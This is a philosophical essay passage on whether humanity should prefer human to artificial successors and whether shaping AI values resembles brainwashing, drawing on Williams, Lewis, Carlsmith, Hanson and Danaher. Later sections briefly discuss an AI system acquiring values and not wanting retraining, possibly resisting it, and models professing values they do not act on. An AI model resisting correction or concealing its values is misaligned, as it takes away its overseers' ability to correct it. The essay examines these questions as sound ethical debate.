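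Either side can offer explanations of this kind. A reader of Kulveit's post objected that one could write almost the same thing about the AI safety movement, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of pessimism about AI. Shiller, by contrast, attributes resistance to replacement to the sort of attachment that also makes people favour their own sex or race. If both diagnoses are correct, both sides should trust their instincts less and pay more attention to the arguments.

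Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous. The most useful of the direct arguments in his appendix is that successionists often defend a modest claim, that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable, and then act as if they had shown that the successions likely to happen if nobody prevents them would be good. Shiller's argument involves custom-made creatures and willing humans, so it supports at most the modest claim. Kulveit adds that humans could become far wiser, individually and together, and that a wiser humanity could still decide to hand over the world. Because we understand consciousness so poorly, we might replace humanity now and destroy something valuable before anyone had worked out what it was.

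## Can it be reasonable to favour human descendants because they are human?

Doubt about whether AI systems would be conscious is a good reason to prefer human descendants, but that reason depends on their being conscious, not on their being human, and better science might remove it. We can test whether any reason would remain by comparing two imaginary worlds a thousand years from now. Each has ten billion conscious inhabitants, and the two populations are equally happy and kind and care equally about music, science and their neighbours. Neither outcome harms anyone alive today. In one world the inhabitants are our biological descendants, while in the other they are artificial and humanity has died out because people gradually stopped having children.

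An impartial judge would have no reason to prefer either world. Someone who accepts all the stipulations and still chooses the human world is giving extra weight to humans because they are human, which Shiller would call a bias. But people often give extra weight to their own children, friends and countries, and few think they should stop.

The size of the extra weight matters too, because no real choice will be so evenly balanced. A mild preference for humans would decide only between futures that were otherwise almost equally good. The earlier example compared 10 billion humans with a welfare of 1 each and 100 billion AI systems with a welfare of 1.5 each. If the AI systems were certainly conscious, someone comparing total welfare would have to multiply human welfare by more than 15 to favour the human future. If there were an even chance that they were conscious, the multiplier would still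 have to be above 7.5.

### Refusing to trade in one's family

Panickssery defends a stronger preference. She prefers her own kind as she prefers her own family, and she wouldn't kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She offers no definition of value that makes biological humans essential, and grants that one would be hard to justify. She expects other people to prefer their own relatives, and doesn't think everyone should prefer hers. She thinks we share an interest in being free to prefer our own.

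Hardly anyone would call that a prejudice, but killing and sterilising people is wrong whoever they are, which complicates the example. Suppose instead that an agency offered to find your sister another loving family and send you a kinder sister. Most people would still refuse, because they love their sister herself rather than qualities that someone else might have more of.

That is a good reason not to exchange people we know, but it doesn't obviously extend to people born in 2500, whom nobody now alive is likely to meet. A closer parallel is a couple who want a baby and learn that, for the same money, they could help strangers to have a happier one. Most people think the couple may have their own. But the couple have no duty to do so, and no grounds for complaint if their neighbours would rather not have children. If family life is the model, people are entitled to go on having human children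 even when artificial ones would fare better, as Shiller more or less accepts, but they have much less ground for objecting if everyone else freely stops.

Panickssery also says that biology hardwired the preference into her. Like Hanson's appeal to evolved instincts, this doesn't settle whether to keep it. Parents who think carefully about their love for their children generally want to keep it, but people often don't want to keep their vengefulness once they have thought carefully about it. Loyalty to our species is harder to classify, because our species has never had a serious competitor and few people have had to think about that loyalty.

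### Williams and the missing point of view

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, argues that loyalty to humans needs no justification from outside human life. In his view, the universe has no point of view, so nothing, including human beings, is important or unimportant to it. People who put humans first may mean only that humans matter more *to us*, without believing that humans matter more in some absolute sense.

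If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are like. Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, thinks such decisions should depend on characteristics like self-awareness and rationality, which we would have to check one individual at a time. Williams asks why those characteristics should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, he replies that we value humanity too. If they are supposed to be better in themselves, he asks from whose point of view they are better.

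If Williams is right, a galaxy of happy AI systems is not better than a planet of people in any absolute sense, and anyone who prefers it is expressing a human value. This would put the impartial case for artificial successors on the same footing as the partial case against them, but it wouldn't show that the partial case is right. Grau (2016), who defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, accepts that he has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality but not humanity. He can only tell them that their values have no firmer foundation than his.

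Williams also tries to argue against the impartial view. Many utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who takes in all suffering equally, and treat our narrower sympathies as a failure to match him. Williams replies that anyone who really took in every creature's suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, whose responses Grau discusses, object that the observer would take in happiness too. Grau answers that no sane and decent person could bear the suffering, however much happiness came with it. Grau may be right, but a good judge doesn't have to feel everything at once. A hospital manager deciding which wards need more nurses would probably decide worse if she felt every patient's pain.

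The aliens in Williams's final example are much like a good artificial successor. They are benevolent, reasonable and far better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much species self-assertion or cultural independence makes societies unstable, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams says that the resisters would be appealing to a real ethical idea, loyalty to one's species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. We already rely on this loyalty whenever we help someone just because they are human. We have never had to spell it out, because no other animal on Earth can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

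Williams then supposes that the aliens, who are wise and fair, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Collaborators who were reluctant to agree couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't another selfish prejudice. Williams says the only question left would be which side you are on.

Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever decide we should be removed, but says we should accept that verdict if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu says that self-interest could justify resistance, but Grau points out that this doesn't tell us whether morality could. Singer's answer is consistent, and readers will differ over whether it refutes his view or shows courage in holding it.

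Williams makes a good case that loyalty to the species is an intelligible reason, but he doesn't say how much it should weigh. His comparison with the Basques also suggests a limit. A Basque who hopes that people will still speak Basque in 2200 wrongs nobody, but one who wanted Basques to govern everyone else would need a further argument. Similarly, loyalty to humanity is a reason for humans to survive and to have enough power to live in their own way. It is therefore a good objection to replacing humans, but a weaker objection to an artificial successor that left them alive and free, unless humans could be secure only by ruling.

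### The charge of speciesism

Critics say that favouring someone for being human is no better than favouring someone for being white. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves seldom appealed to race alone. They claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, and these false claims helped to keep the system going. People who favour humans don't usually offer false justifications like these. Savulescu calls this difference an accident, since a racist could refuse to give further reasons and someone who favours humans could invent bad ones. Grau says that Williams was describing how the attitudes have actually worked, not how they must work. That is a fair reading, but it gives little support to favouring humans because, as Williams admits, a prejudice may still be a prejudice even if nobody makes excuses for it.

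Williams also distinguishes our attitude to animals from racism. With animals, he says, the only question is how we should treat them, because they can't ask for a justification or argue back. A white man who thought this was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced. This defence of our attitude to animals can't simply be reused for AI, because AI systems can argue, and sufficiently advanced ones might have their own view of how humans and AI should live together. Williams says that anyone who thought only about how we should treat his aliens would have seriously underestimated the problem, and the same applies to an artificial successor.

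Savulescu's most persistent objection is that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends only on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He says we probably wouldn't mind much, so species can't be what we care about. Grau instead concludes from the same example that the concept that matters to us is the everyday idea of a fellow human being, which is much older than genetics and would still include our silicon neighbours.

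This is a good answer to the complaint about chromosomes, but it makes the concept harder to use against AI. If people made of silicon can be human in the sense that matters, flesh and blood aren't essential. The neighbours seem to count as human because they look and live as we do and because we have always treated them as our own. Some artificial beings might eventually meet that standard by living among us for generations, but a population of AI systems that took shape within a decade and ran in data centres would not.

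Whether a preference for humans resembles racism also depends on whether the AI systems exist yet. In the choice between the two future worlds, they don't, so choosing the human world doesn't deny anyone a job, a vote or a decent life. A total utilitarian would say that failing to create happy beings can still be a serious loss, but that is a different fault from oppression. Once conscious AI systems exist, ignoring their pain because they run on silicon is much more like racism. A person can therefore hope that humanity has human successors and also insist on treating every conscious AI well.

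### Who would "we" be after the alterations?

People who are loyal to their own kind need some account of who belongs to it, and genetic engineering and uploading make that account hard to give. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli approaches this problem through the dispute about what each of us fundamentally is.

According to *animalism*, you are a human organism, while on the *psychological approach* you are a mind or self that your organism supports. If surgeons moved your brain into another body and your memories and character went with it, many people would say that you had gone too. On that view, you can't be identical to the organism you left behind.

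Sauchelli finds plain animalism too narrow for many people who worry about human extinction, because it implies that we would die out if our descendants evolved into a new species. An animalist can avoid this by including in "us" the members of any species that is properly related to Homo sapiens, through ancestry and perhaps by carrying on our culture. Sauchelli calls this view H-animalism but doubts that such an open-ended condition could define what we are.

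H-animalism still has trouble if people replace everything except their brains with artificial parts, because the original organisms would not survive. Under the psychological approach those people could survive, but its supporters disagree about uploads and AI. Some think a mind like ours needs living tissue. Functionalists think a mental state depends on what it does, so anything organised in the right way could have it.

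| What we are | A new species descended from us | Human brains in artificial bodies | Uploads | Conscious AI with human-like minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals of the species Homo sapiens | No | No | No | No |
| Animals of our species or a properly related one | Yes | No | No | No |
| Minds that need living tissue | Yes | Yes | No | Not on computer chips |
| Minds that any suitable system could support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

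The table shows whether the successors would be some of "us" on each view. None of the views simply includes human descendants and excludes AI. The strictest animalist must regard even a wise and gentle new human species as a replacement for us. A functionalist might have to welcome some AI systems as, in Sauchelli's phrase, "exceptionally gifted brethren". Sauchelli doesn't argue for any of the views, but doubts that current AI systems are some of us, because it isn't clear that digital systems can have the right kind of consciousness.

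These theories have other surprising consequences. If our survival depends on continuous memory, an event that wiped everyone's memories would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone's body stayed healthy. One version of animalism implies that a corpse is still one of us, so that version is a poor guide to who should inherit the world.

Our reasons for loyalty may not come from a theory of what we are. If having a suitable mind were enough to make someone one of "us", Williams's aliens might qualify too, and the humans who resist them would not be resisting outsiders. People are usually partial to those they share a history with. This gives uploads a stronger claim to our loyalty than newly built AI systems with equally good minds. An upload of your brother remembers your childhood, and if he really is your brother, you have the same reasons to care about him as before. Hardly anyone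 has such a tie to a new AI. After twenty generations of uploads, though, the personal tie will have faded, leaving only distant ancestry.

Finneron-Burns, who includes human bodies in her definition of humanity, says that it may simply matter to us that beings with human bodies carry on. Sauchelli objects that a feeling of kinship needs a strong enough rationale before it can guide rational choices, such as which policies to adopt. Williams would presumably answer that we have to stop asking for further reasons somewhere, and that stopping at "they're human" is no worse than stopping at "they're conscious".

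### Scheffler's doomsday

Future strangers might matter to us for reasons other than kinship. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of the meaning in our lives depends on other people living after us. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* sets out the two thought experiments behind this claim.

In Scheffler's first scenario, you will live a long, normal life, but you know that some catastrophe, such as an asteroid, will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects this knowledge to be devastating even though you won't die any sooner, and to make many of your projects seem pointless. If you were looking for a cure for cancer, you might wonder why you should bother when nobody would be left to need it.

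That reaction might only be grief for children and friends who would die in the catastrophe, so in the second thought experiment nobody dies early. Humanity has become infertile, as in *The Children of Men*, and the people now alive will be the last. Scheffler expects despair here too, and concludes that we depend on the future existence of people we'll never know. He calls them our collective afterlife, in a non-supernatural sense.

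The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that this makes life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation gets its meaning from the next and the last one gets none. Danaher doubts that the misfortune of some distant generation would make our own lives less meaningful. It does seem unlikely that a violinist's life today is worth less because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable. But the prospect of humanity ending within a century might well affect how people live now.

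Scheffler's claim gives us a more personal reason than total welfare to care about who succeeds us. We need successors who will carry on what we have been doing, and a vast number of happy strangers with no interest in it wouldn't meet that need. It is less clear that the successors have to be human.

### Danaher's artificial offspring

Danaher thinks they don't. By artificial offspring he means beings that people build, such as robots, with interests and values much like ours but without our frailty. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. The argument runs as follows:

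1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely than having biological offspring to secure a collective afterlife of the right kind.
5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

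Danaher takes the first premise from Scheffler, except that he allows the afterlife to consist of "human-like" beings. The second is about what would make our own lives go better, and he says it doesn't create an all-things-considered duty. The third follows from the first two. The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth, which claims both that artificial offspring could provide a collective afterlife and that they would provide a better one.

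Danaher uses Scheffler's infertility case to argue that AIs could take the place of human descendants. He thinks it shows that the next generation need not be our own genetic children, as long as they have similar minds, values and projects. But everyone in the case is human, so although it separates our children from other people's, it can't show that species is irrelevant.

Danaher tests this more directly by rerunning the doomsday case with artificial beings as the next generation, and reports that their destruction would upset him just as much. A better test would alter the infertility case so that the last humans know that beings like Data will take over the hospitals, universities and orchestras, and will love these institutions as we do. Many people would surely feel much less despair than if nobody were coming. Any despair they still felt would measure how much they care that their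 successors are human.

The cancer researcher is also an awkward example for Danaher. Danaher's artificial offspring don't get ill, so a cure would be as useless if they replaced us as it would be if no one did. They might continue mathematics and music, but much of people's work, from medicine to cookery, matters because humans have bodies. In reply to a similar objection, Danaher says that the pursuit of knowledge, the creation of art and the relief of suffering don't depend much on biology. This is plausible for knowledge but less so for art, since much of it is about love, birth and death.

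Danaher gives several reasons to think artificial offspring would be better than human ones. They could pursue science, art and moral improvement tirelessly and with less weakness of will. They could survive journeys between the stars, so our projects might outlast the Earth. Nobody would have to go through pregnancy to produce them, and they might detect danger without feeling pain. Like Shiller, Danaher would rather create offspring from scratch than alter human bodies, but he adds that sufficiently enhanced people would also count as artificial offspring.

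Most of these advantages depend on the offspring having experiences and sharing our concerns, which is where the fourth premise is weakest. Danaher argues that we can infer that other humans are conscious only from their behaviour, so we should apply the same standard to artificial beings. He says the possibility that robots are unconscious should worry us no more than the possibility that all future humans are. But we also know that other humans have brains like ours, whereas an AI could have learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

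The premise also makes a claim about probability, which we can test with invented numbers. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of lasting for a very long time, and an attempt to create artificial offspring has a 30% chance of producing beings that are conscious, care about our projects and last as long. Relying on such offspring instead of humans would lower the chance that somebody carries on from 80% to 30%, while adding them to humanity would raise it to 86% if the chances are independent. But if the attempt had more than about an 11% chance of destroying humanity, it would make a collective afterlife less likely overall.

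Danaher accepts that we could pursue the biological and artificial routes to a collective afterlife together, and says we should proceed with care. His argument is fairly persuasive with that concession, but it then supports having artificial successors alongside human descendants. Someone who wants a collective afterlife for Scheffler's reasons would gain little by giving up the human one.

### What people say about extinction

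Psychologists have begun to test whether other people share philosophers' reactions to such cases. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the British and American public and Oxford students to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit's original comparison used a war that kills 99%. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Those who also agreed with Parfit that the difference between the two catastrophes is greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the smaller one were treating extinction as uniquely bad.

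In the British sample of 1,251 people and the American sample of 855, the researchers assigned participants at random to five versions of the question. The 196 students saw only two. These percentages of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
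| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% | – |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| It kills people, but any surviving humanity reaches a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. People were more likely to think in terms of the species when the victims were zebras, which suggests that most of us care more readily about individual humans than about humanity as a whole. The sterilisation version, which resembles Scheffler's infertility case, had a clear effect in Britain but a smaller and statistically insignificant one in America.

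This isn't quite the reaction Scheffler leads one to expect, but it doesn't refute him. Participants were judging how bad an outcome was, and someone could find the deaths of billions worse than the loss of the future while also finding life emptier without a future. The utopia result also doesn't show whether people want the future to be *human*, because the text described extinction as the end of all human knowledge and culture, as well as of human beings. A good artificial successor would preserve the knowledge and culture.

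More recent surveys leave the same ambiguity. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two American samples (185 and 251 people) and a Chinese one (143 people). In each sample, 66% to 70% said that human extinction within a century would be bad, 21% to 27% that it would be neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% that it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. If humanity declined painlessly and voluntarily and an artificial successor continued our science, that would meet the first and third objections. Whether it met the second would depend on whether the duty is to protect human generations or whoever comes next.

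Attitudes to AI itself look more hostile. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a nationally representative survey of American adults in which, in 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. Loyalty to humans could explain support for the second ban, since an impartial judge of successors would count sentience in AI's favour. But people could also support it because sentient AI might suffer, and wanting to ban the building of something doesn't imply a view on whether it should inherit the world.

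*Substratism* is more relevant to the comparison between equal worlds. The term means giving AI systems less moral concern because they are made of silicon and wires instead of flesh and blood. The paper develops a scale to measure this attitude in five studies with 2,129 participants, and reports that people give AI little moral concern even when told that it is indistinguishable from a human. Some participants may have doubted what they were told and assumed that nothing made of wires could feel. If so, their answers reflected a belief about consciousness rather than a view that conscious machines matter less. Calling the attitude a bias also assumes that it is unjustified, which is the moral question at issue.

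How much such findings matter depends on who is right about the source of moral reasons. For Singer, a majority in favour of humans no more proves that humans deserve priority than a majority in favour of one race would prove that race does. For Williams, our reasons grow out of people's actual attachments, so it would count against his view if few people had this one. But he needs attachments that people would keep after thinking about them, and a quick answer to a questionnaire is weak evidence of those. Someone who prefers human successors only because they picture AI as mere machinery might change their mind after ten years of working beside a conscious machine, while someone who prefers them out of loyalty might like the machine very much and still want their own species to carry on.

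## How far may the living shape the values of their successors?

People who want successors like themselves, whether from loyalty or fear of strangers, have a motive to shape their successors' values. Parents routinely act on this motive when they teach their children a language, a religion or the lack of one, and whether hitting people is acceptable. Hardly anyone objects to this, but many people would object if parents could fix their children's opinions for life. AI developers try to settle in advance what their systems will care about, which Hanson thinks is much more like fixing someone's opinions than bringing up a child.

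### Value totalitarianism

In the 2012 comment that Bensinger republished, Hanson calls those with this ambition *value totalitarians*, which he defines as central powers that try to prevent unwanted changes in values by controlling everything to do with values. He compares them to political totalitarians, central powers that try to prevent unwanted political change by controlling social institutions in detail. Just as political totalitarians will give up economic growth to stay in control, he says, value totalitarians want the world to put off making more capable descendants until they can be sure what those descendants will want.

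Hanson was describing Muehlhauser and Salamon, who wanted AI to have a transparent design and clearly specified goals, and wanted progress to slow down until someone knew how to build it. (Bensinger is confident they would reject the description.) Hanson doubts the plan is feasible. Transparent AI would have to come early and be efficient, and either every team would have to adopt good values or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others. He is wary of the power this would require. He also notes that we teach children values but are often revolted by children indoctrinated so thoroughly that they can no longer question what they learned. Even so, he concedes that value totalitarianism deserves a place among the possible responses to conflict between generations.

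His worries about concentrated power and indoctrination don't always apply to the same cases. A world government that stopped everyone from building murderous AI would hold frightening power without indoctrinating any AI, and a hobbyist could indoctrinate a chatbot without having much power.

Hanson also thinks the control would be unfair. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace asks whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants will forget what we care about. Hanson replies that this seems neither feasible nor fair, since we choose who we want to become and our descendants should be able to do the same. He asks her to imagine that people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like. Grace points out that people in 1960 did build the computers they wanted. Hanson agrees, but says they didn't constrain all later computers. Nor did they spend twenty years thinking before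 they built any, and he says that doing so would have taught them very little.

The example is a good argument for leaving later people some options. It doesn't show that we owe machines the same, because computers never chose what they became. Hanson also exaggerates the choice our ancestors left us. Nobody picks their first values, and he thinks people mostly take on the values their circumstances reward. Our ancestors left us able to change our minds afterwards, so fairness would seem to require that we leave our successors the same ability, but it would still allow us to give them their first values.

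In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson says that denying digital minds the cultural freedom each human generation has looks a lot like slavery. In Quillette, he took "aligned" AI to mean AI that is forever enslaved or mind-controlled. He adds in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that human descendants were never going to be aligned in that sense either.

Slavery and mind control are different wrongs. A slave-owner makes people act against their will, while someone who controls minds changes what people want. An AI that wanted to be helpful from the start would suffer neither. A reader of *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* imagined a person who, by natural accident, wants nothing more than to clean houses for almost no pay. The reader thought that letting this person clean houses wouldn't be slavery, and that forbidding it might even be cruel, but was much less sure that anyone should deliberately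 create such a person. Treating the cleaner well afterwards doesn't settle whether it was right to create them.

### Lewis and the Conditioners

C. S. Lewis asked a similar question about human beings in *The Abolition of Man* (1943; Distributed Proofreaders Canada e-book, 2015). He argues that what people call Man's power over Nature is really the power of some people over others, "with Nature as its instrument". His examples are the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Those who own or sell these things can withhold them from others, and the aeroplane and the wireless can also be used to bomb people and spread propaganda to them. Contraception gives the living power over people who don't exist yet, because the living can prevent their existence or, through selective breeding, make them into whatever one generation happens to prefer.

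Lewis then extends this argument to later generations. Every generation shapes the ones after it and partly resists the influence of the ones before. Suppose that one age learns to make its descendants whatever it pleases, through eugenics and a perfected psychology. Everyone born later will have less power than the people of that age, however wonderful their machines, because those people will have decided in advance how the machines are used. Even within the dominant age, a few hundred people, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would decide for billions.

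Teachers have long had plans of this sort. Lewis notes that Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no talent for poetry. Such plans mostly failed, which Lewis credits to the obstinacy of mothers, nurses and especially children. The Conditioners would have the means to succeed, but Lewis thinks the change of motive matters even more than the increase in power. Older teachers believed that they and their pupils were subject to the same moral law, which he calls the *Tao* and thinks cultures everywhere have recognised. He compares their teaching to the way old birds teach young ones to fly. The Conditioners would regard morality as one more natural process to manipulate, so they would treat people as a poultry-keeper treats chicks.

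Lewis argues that the Conditioners, even if they aren't wicked, have no standard left to choose by. They can't appeal to duty to decide whether people should go on having a sense of duty, because that is what they are deciding. They can act only on their impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and the weather. Humanity's conquest of human nature would therefore leave it at the mercy of whatever nature made a few people want.

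Carlsmith takes the comparison with AI seriously in *On the abolition of man*. If AI brings the power over future minds that many people expect, some people now alive might end up much like the Conditioners. Even if everyone on Earth decided together, fairly and democratically, they would be a tiny group compared with all the beings their decision would affect.

He rejects most of Lewis's reasoning, though. Lewis warns that without the Tao we must be tyrants, but this is no evidence that the Tao exists. If it doesn't, Lewis's complaint also applies to ordinary parents, such as the Roman father in his own example, who teaches his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. Without an objective morality, the father is doing the same thing as the Conditioners with less powerful tools.

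Such a father can't avoid the problem by influencing his son only in ways the boy would endorse, since a small child has few settled values to consult. Carlsmith imagines a parent who wants to teach a child to share but wonders whether the child is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness. The child probably isn't anything so definite yet. Carlsmith describes young children as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, so someone else has to shape some of their values.

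He also thinks the Conditioners could choose without the Tao. If people who love joy gained the power to love cruelty instead, they could refuse because the change would lead to a crueller world, which they don't want. Lewis would object that they are using their love of joy to decide whether to keep it. They are, but people who wonder whether to become more patient or less jealous also have to judge with the values they already have, and we don't think that makes them incapable of deciding.

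### Sally, Bill and the boulder

The word "brainwashing" implies that the person being brainwashed already exists. In his earlier essay on Hanson, Carlsmith describes a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. You can divert it towards another button, which will create Bill, a deontologist (someone who thinks morality is largely about duties and rules). If you do, you have chosen who will exist, but you haven't brainwashed or lobotomised Sally, because she never existed.

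The non-identity problem applies to values as well as welfare. Suppose a government redesigns its schools to make people more generous. Pupils already enrolled might complain that the schools changed them. But a generous woman born in 2250 can't complain that the reform kept her from being a contented miser, because without it other people would have been born instead of her. Carlsmith says that nearly all our influence on distant generations is like this, so it is usually a mistake to accuse us of brainwashing them.

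Lewis could still say that Bill isn't free, since somebody else decided what he would want. Carlsmith thinks this treats freedom as a fixed stock, so that whatever the maker uses is lost to the person made. Suppose you know that whoever you create will receive a machine that can produce either joy or paperclips, and you create the person who will choose joy. That person can still think for as long as he likes, and nobody is threatening him. If he had ended up with exactly the same brain by accident, it is hard to see how he would have been freer. Carlsmith relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though it has causes. People who reject compatibilism will say that Bill isn't free, but most of them will have to say the same about everybody else.

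So creating Bill doesn't override anyone's values or take away his freedom. But the same defence covers someone who diverts the boulder from Bill to Sally, or who creates a million people longing to clean houses. Bill's gratitude is no defence either, since Sally would have been just as grateful if you had left the boulder alone. If some of these acts are wrong, it must be for a reason other than overriding someone's values or taking away their freedom.

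Carlsmith suggests several ways in which shaping successors' values could wrong someone or be a moral mistake. The new beings might be unhappy that they exist or that they have the values they do. Their makers might fail to give them resources or rights they are owed. Other people who have to live with the new beings might reasonably object. Or the makers might have chosen values that they would themselves reject after more thought. Carlsmith also mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all devoted to his regime. The dictator replaced no copy's earlier self, but this still looks like tyranny over the future. I think the wrong is that the dictator denies everyone else a say in what comes next, which is the part of Lewis's complaint that doesn't depend on the Tao.

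### When training changes someone who exists

If developers could write a complete mind from scratch and switch it on, they would be in the position of the person with the boulder. Carlsmith points out that current training is quite different. Developers run a neural network, adjust the strengths of its internal connections so that it behaves more as they want, and repeat this a huge number of times. During this process, the system might acquire values of its own and not want anyone to change them. Further training would then be like breaking into Sally's house while she slept and altering her brain until she cared about what Bill cares about.

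The comparison is troubling only if the half-trained system can be wronged. If it has no experiences and no interests, editing it is no worse than editing a spreadsheet. If it has either, the developers can't use the non-identity problem as a defence, because the system that could be wronged already exists. They can keep a copy of the earlier version, which nobody can do with a human brain, and that might matter. But a stored copy that never runs again may not be much better off than an overwritten one.

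Carlsmith thinks changing someone's values against their will isn't always wrong. He imagines a Nazi about to kill five children. You have no bullets, only a dart with a drug that will permanently make the man kind, a change he wouldn't accept even after long reflection. Carlsmith thinks you may fire the dart, and that you should choose it over a bullet if you have both. But he thinks you may not fire it at a law-abiding woman who stacks boxes of paperclips in her back garden, however odd her values are. In his view, the dart is justified because the Nazi's values are leading him to murder, not because they differ from ours.

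Applied to AI, this would allow developers to retrain a system so that it doesn't kill or rob people, especially if the developers have no gentler way to stop it. Retraining the system to share our tastes or to be a perfect servant would be much harder to justify. "Alignment" can mean either kind of retraining, and much of Hanson's criticism is more persuasive against trying to make a perfect servant.

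The dart case is easier than the one AI developers face, because the Nazi has already raised his gun. Developers usually have to act on a suspicion about what a system might do later, and we don't let people fire darts at everyone who might someday become a murderer. But waiting until a powerful AI is about to do harm could be fatal. It may be best to shape a system's values as early as possible, when there is less of a settled will to override. Acting early would also be prudent if a more capable system could resist.

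### Upbringing, embryo editing and training

Gene editing would give parents a power somewhere between upbringing and Lewis's conditioning. MIT Technology Review's *The Trouble with Knowledge* describes a growing fear that one generation will exercise what the bioethicist Leon Kass has called "genetic despotism" over the next.

| | Raising a child | Editing an embryo | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|
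| Who is affected? | A child who exists and is slowly acquiring values | A future person, and her descendants if they inherit the edit | Perhaps the system itself, and everyone who deals with its copies |
| Can the result dissent later? | Yes, and nearly every child does | Yes, unless the edit made her more docile, but she can't undo it | Only if training leaves it able and willing to, and further training can remove the dissent |
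| Who could object at the time? | The child, more and more; relatives; the state | Parents, doctors and regulators, but not the embryo | Staff, governments and the public, and perhaps the half-trained system |

Parents have limited power to shape their children's values. A child has a temperament her parents didn't choose, hears other views from friends and teachers, and eventually leaves home. If she still agrees with her parents at thirty, this usually reflects some judgment of her own, because she has had many chances to change her mind.

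Parents who pick one embryo out of five decide which person will exist, whereas parents who edit a single embryo probably change someone who would have existed anyway. If they make that child more docile, she can complain that she would otherwise have been bolder, and the non-identity problem doesn't defeat that complaint. But the edit didn't override her values, because she had none yet. In practice, parents couldn't give a child a creed by editing, because what people believe depends so heavily on what happens to them after birth.

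Model developers can change a model directly, test the result, and try again if they don't like it. One round of training can shape millions of running copies. But developers lack the Conditioners' precision, since a model may profess the right values and then act on others. Their access also makes a model's agreement hard to interpret, just as parents could no longer tell what a teenager thought if they could retrain the teenager in the same way. If a model says it is happy with its values, its developers may simply have trained it to say so, and if it objects, they can train the objection away.

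There may be practical reasons to hold back from shaping AI systems' values even if the systems have no moral status. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that we might give AI systems some control over their own values to foster cooperation. They add that creating such systems at all may be unwise if safer ones would be about as useful.

### Is there any way not to choose?

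In his reply to Hanson's 2012 comment, Bensinger argues that critics can accuse developers of brainwashing AI whatever they do. Suppose one method of building AI would produce a friendly system and another an unfriendly one. A critic can say that the friendly method brainwashes AI, or cruelly prevents the unfriendly system from existing, but can make the same accusations against the unfriendly method. Bensinger grants that unfriendly AI is probably much easier to build, but denies that either this or building it blindfolded makes any moral difference.

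A reader objected that research doesn't work like that, because early versions have to be simple and developers need freedom to experiment. This may explain why the early choices are crude, but the people who make them are still responsible for the result.

Carlsmith sees some merit in the idea that it is more respectful to leave a successor's values to nature or chance, because chance can't dominate anybody the way a dictator can. But he doesn't think it is always better, since unguided nature also gave us smallpox and dementia. Stepping back also often leaves the decision to other people, who have no more right to make it than we do. With AI there isn't much of a natural default anyway, because if developers don't think about a system's values, those values will come from whatever data was available and whatever behaviour sold well.

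Bensinger's argument leaves out the option of not building the system. Someone who never has children doesn't choose any child's values. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky on AI systems that might matter morally: "I'm not ready to be a father". If one company abstains, it may only leave the choice to its competitors, but governments acting together could keep such systems from being built, at least for a time.

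Some choices control successors more than others. Parents can't avoid choosing a child's first language, but they can leave the child free to learn a second. Developers could likewise give an AI starting values that include listening to arguments and changing its mind. A reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed a rule that each generation may undo what earlier ones decided but may not prevent the next from doing the same. Ordinary upbringing satisfies this rule, while the Conditioners break it. The rule also gives Hanson most of the fairness he asks for, while still letting us care about how our successors begin.

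In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson thinks a long period of correction is possible. Developers would then need to settle less at the start and could act more like parents, who correct mistakes as they go. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first sufficiently powerful system may allow no corrections, and its makers will be choosing for everyone after them whether they want to or not.

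### Principle or degree?

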